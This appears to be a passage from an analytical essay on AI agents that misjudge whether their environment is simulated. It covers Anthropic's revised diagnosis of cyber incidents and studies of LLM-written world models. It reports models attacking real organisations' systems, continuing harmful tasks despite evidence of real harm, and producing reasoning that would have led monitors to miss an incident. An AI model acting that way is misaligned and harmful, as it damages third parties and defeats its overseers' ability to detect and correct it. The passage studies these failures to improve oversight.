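An agent with strong evidence that its setting is simulated can reasonably discount a single sign that it is real, but several signs together can outweigh that evidence. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99 per cent sure that its setting is simulated, and the agent then finds three independent signs, each ten times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. After one sign, a simulation is still about 91 per cent likely. After all three, the odds of a real setting have risen from 1:99 to 1,000:99, so a real setting is about 91 per cent likely. An agent that explains away each sign and returns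 to 99 per cent before considering the next will never reach that conclusion.

### Whether the models believed what they wrote

In September, Anthropic withdrew its simple explanation. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. The new assessment identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, in which it continued the task even though this could do harm. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had not yet studied in the same depth.

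*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, describes a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown tool results from a cyber incident, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged the results to come from real systems in 79 per cent of cases, while Mythos 5 had been much less likely to do so during the incident. This suggests bias, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the original model had also seen an earlier prompt that gave it some reason to expect a simulation.

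In a second, more informative test, Anthropic changed the evidence in the transcripts and restarted the models from those points. When the evidence of a real setting was clearer, Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had several times noticed signs that the setting was real and noted that its next step would work whether or not it was. If changing what a model writes about its situation hardly affects what it does, a misreading is unlikely to be the only cause of its behavior.

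Opus 4.7 more clearly misread its situation, wrongly assuming it had permission to attack. It correctly recognised that the company was real, but treated it as a legitimate target because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. That may have been luck, because the model continued in most of Anthropic's re-runs from points in the transcript.

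Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not apply to real systems.

### Scenarios written out as explicit models

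Anthropic had to reconstruct from long transcripts how its models interpreted their situation. Researchers can instead ask a language model to write out its understanding of a situation before anyone acts on that understanding. A written account is easier to inspect than an implicit model, such as the incoherent street map that a taxi model's directions implied.

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn plain-English descriptions into formal models that a planning program could search for a good course of action. Each formal model had to list the participants, the possible states, the actions open to each participant, the probabilities of what happens next and what each participant can observe. The researchers analysed 410 outputs: 135 for simple games, 135 for open-ended situations, such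 as sharing scarce resources, and 140 for situations that depend on local customs.

Omissions and inventions were scored separately. *Coverage* is the share of a reference model that the output reproduces, so omissions lower it. *Precision* is the share of the output that the reference supports, so inventions lower it. Suppose a reference has ten elements. An output with five elements, four of them in the reference, has 40 per cent coverage and 80 per cent precision. An output with 16 elements, eight of them in the reference, has 80 per cent coverage and 50 per cent precision.

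| Model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Open situations: coverage | Open situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 14% | 72% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 49% | 21% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 45% | 30% | 82% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 41% | 35% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 27% | 38% | 82% |

The games and the open situations use different scoring methods, so scores are comparable only within each kind of task. In the games, precision was lower than coverage for every language model, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the models mainly added things. For one game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four bids and 101 states, although the task ruled out inventing bids. In the open situations, four of the five language models mainly left things out. Claude Opus 5 left out much less but added more.

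Running successfully is weak evidence that a formal model is correct. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. All 135 also passed an automated checklist of expected and forbidden content.

The low game scores are partly due to how the researchers matched the outputs to the references. A simpler method that compared collections of features gave the same outputs 78 to 94 per cent coverage. The stricter method can penalise an output for dividing a situation into finer steps than the reference does, even if the output leaves nothing out. In the open situations, several models may be reasonable. Djaffal and colleagues plan to have people label what each scenario must, may and must not include, but have not yet done so. Until then, the scores measure how far the outputs differ from particular references, and only some of those differences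 will be mistakes.

The most worrying differences appeared when the researchers changed only the location. In one scenario, a robot that supports a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the location was a crowded part of India, Llama's model let the robot go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. When it was a Native American setting in the United States, the robot had to go through a chain of 16 states. The researchers had not specified any difference in procedures. But they generated only one output for each location, so some of the difference could be random.

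A planner that uses such a model cannot detect these problems. If the formal model leaves out the manager's right to reply, the planner will never consider it, however thoroughly it searches.

### Keeping a described world running

A world model that starts out correct must also stay correct as events occur. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight language models and a program that stores the state of a small world. In the main part of the test, a language model receives a story in instalments and uses tools to enter each event into the program. The program rejects entries in the wrong format, but it does not supply events that the language model omits.

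In one example, a courier brings a card to a guard, who uses it to open a gate. The story may not mention that the courier hands over the card, but the guard can't use it until that happens. A model might leave out the handover or record it after the gate opens. Either way, the gate ends up open, as it should, so checking only the final state would miss the error.

Chen and colleagues therefore used two scores. *Completion* measures whether the required events and objects are present and nothing forbidden has happened. *Relation* measures whether the events have the right causes, order and timing. On the nine stories that all eight models attempted, completion ranged from 69 to 81 per cent and relation from 51 to 74 per cent. The researchers chose these stories because they distinguished well between the first three models, so the scores do not represent stories in general. Another language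 model judged which events had occurred, and some of its judgements may be wrong.

The researchers then removed some of the prepared structure. In the easiest version, the model received the types of object, the objects themselves and the actions they allowed. In the hardest, it received only a map and had to build the rest. The average pass rate for causal relations fell from 68 per cent in the easiest version to 36 per cent in the hardest.

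In a smaller part of the test, models had to predict how a world would change in six cases. A program calculated the exact answer and compared it with each predicted change, using a score that combines coverage and precision.

| Information available | Range of scores across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Explicit rules, no feedback | 0.24–0.72 |
| General descriptions, no feedback | 0.03–0.15 |
| General descriptions, feedback after each action | 0.16–0.53 |

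Given only general descriptions, the models could often predict which rules would apply but not the resulting values. Similarly, someone who knows that a tank leaks can predict that its level will fall, but needs the leak rate to predict how far.

Feedback helped a great deal, but mainly by correcting the starting point of the next prediction. Scores under general descriptions fell from 0.27 early in a case to 0.04 late without feedback, but only from 0.43 to 0.39 with it. When the models had to predict 48 time units ahead without new information, they averaged only about 0.15. This resembles the drift in the rollouts of learned simulators.

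### Asking, checking and writing things down

None of these studies compares the same agent with and without the chance to ask questions, so the evidence on whether asking helps is indirect. Claudius could ask Andon Labs anything for free and still quoted prices it had not checked. An agent has to notice that it is missing something before it will ask, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption that the real company was a legitimate target. Someone also has to be there to answer, and no person intervened during the cybersecurity runs that Anthropic analysed in depth. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

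Requiring an agent to check is more promising than letting it ask, because the requirement applies even when the agent has no doubts. The second phase of Project Vend supports this for prices and delivery times, which have definite answers that a search can find. Gathering information helps less when the agent has to interpret what it finds. The internal research model investigated its surroundings at length, and most of the evidence it found indicated that it was on the real internet, but it at first concluded that it was not.

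Operators can also state more of their assumptions explicitly. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompts had clearly listed which systems were part of the exercise. The re-runs of Opus 4.7 make this plausible for that model. There is less reason for confidence about Mythos 5, which continued despite clearer evidence that its surroundings were real.

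An explicit record reduces forgetting, as it did when Claudius could always look up what it had paid. But in the World Agent test, a program stored the whole state perfectly and the models still entered events in the wrong order or left them out. Running one of the models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, in a different agent framework raised its completion score only from 74.4 to 74.7 per cent. This single comparison suggests that extra software helps when it supplies a fact the agent lacks, such as a purchase price, and much less when the agent has to work out what the story implies.

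A record that the agent writes itself can also mislead whoever checks it. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A log of network connections would have shown traffic to outside systems regardless of what the model wrote, and Anthropic acknowledges that watching such logs during the tests could have revealed the problem sooner.
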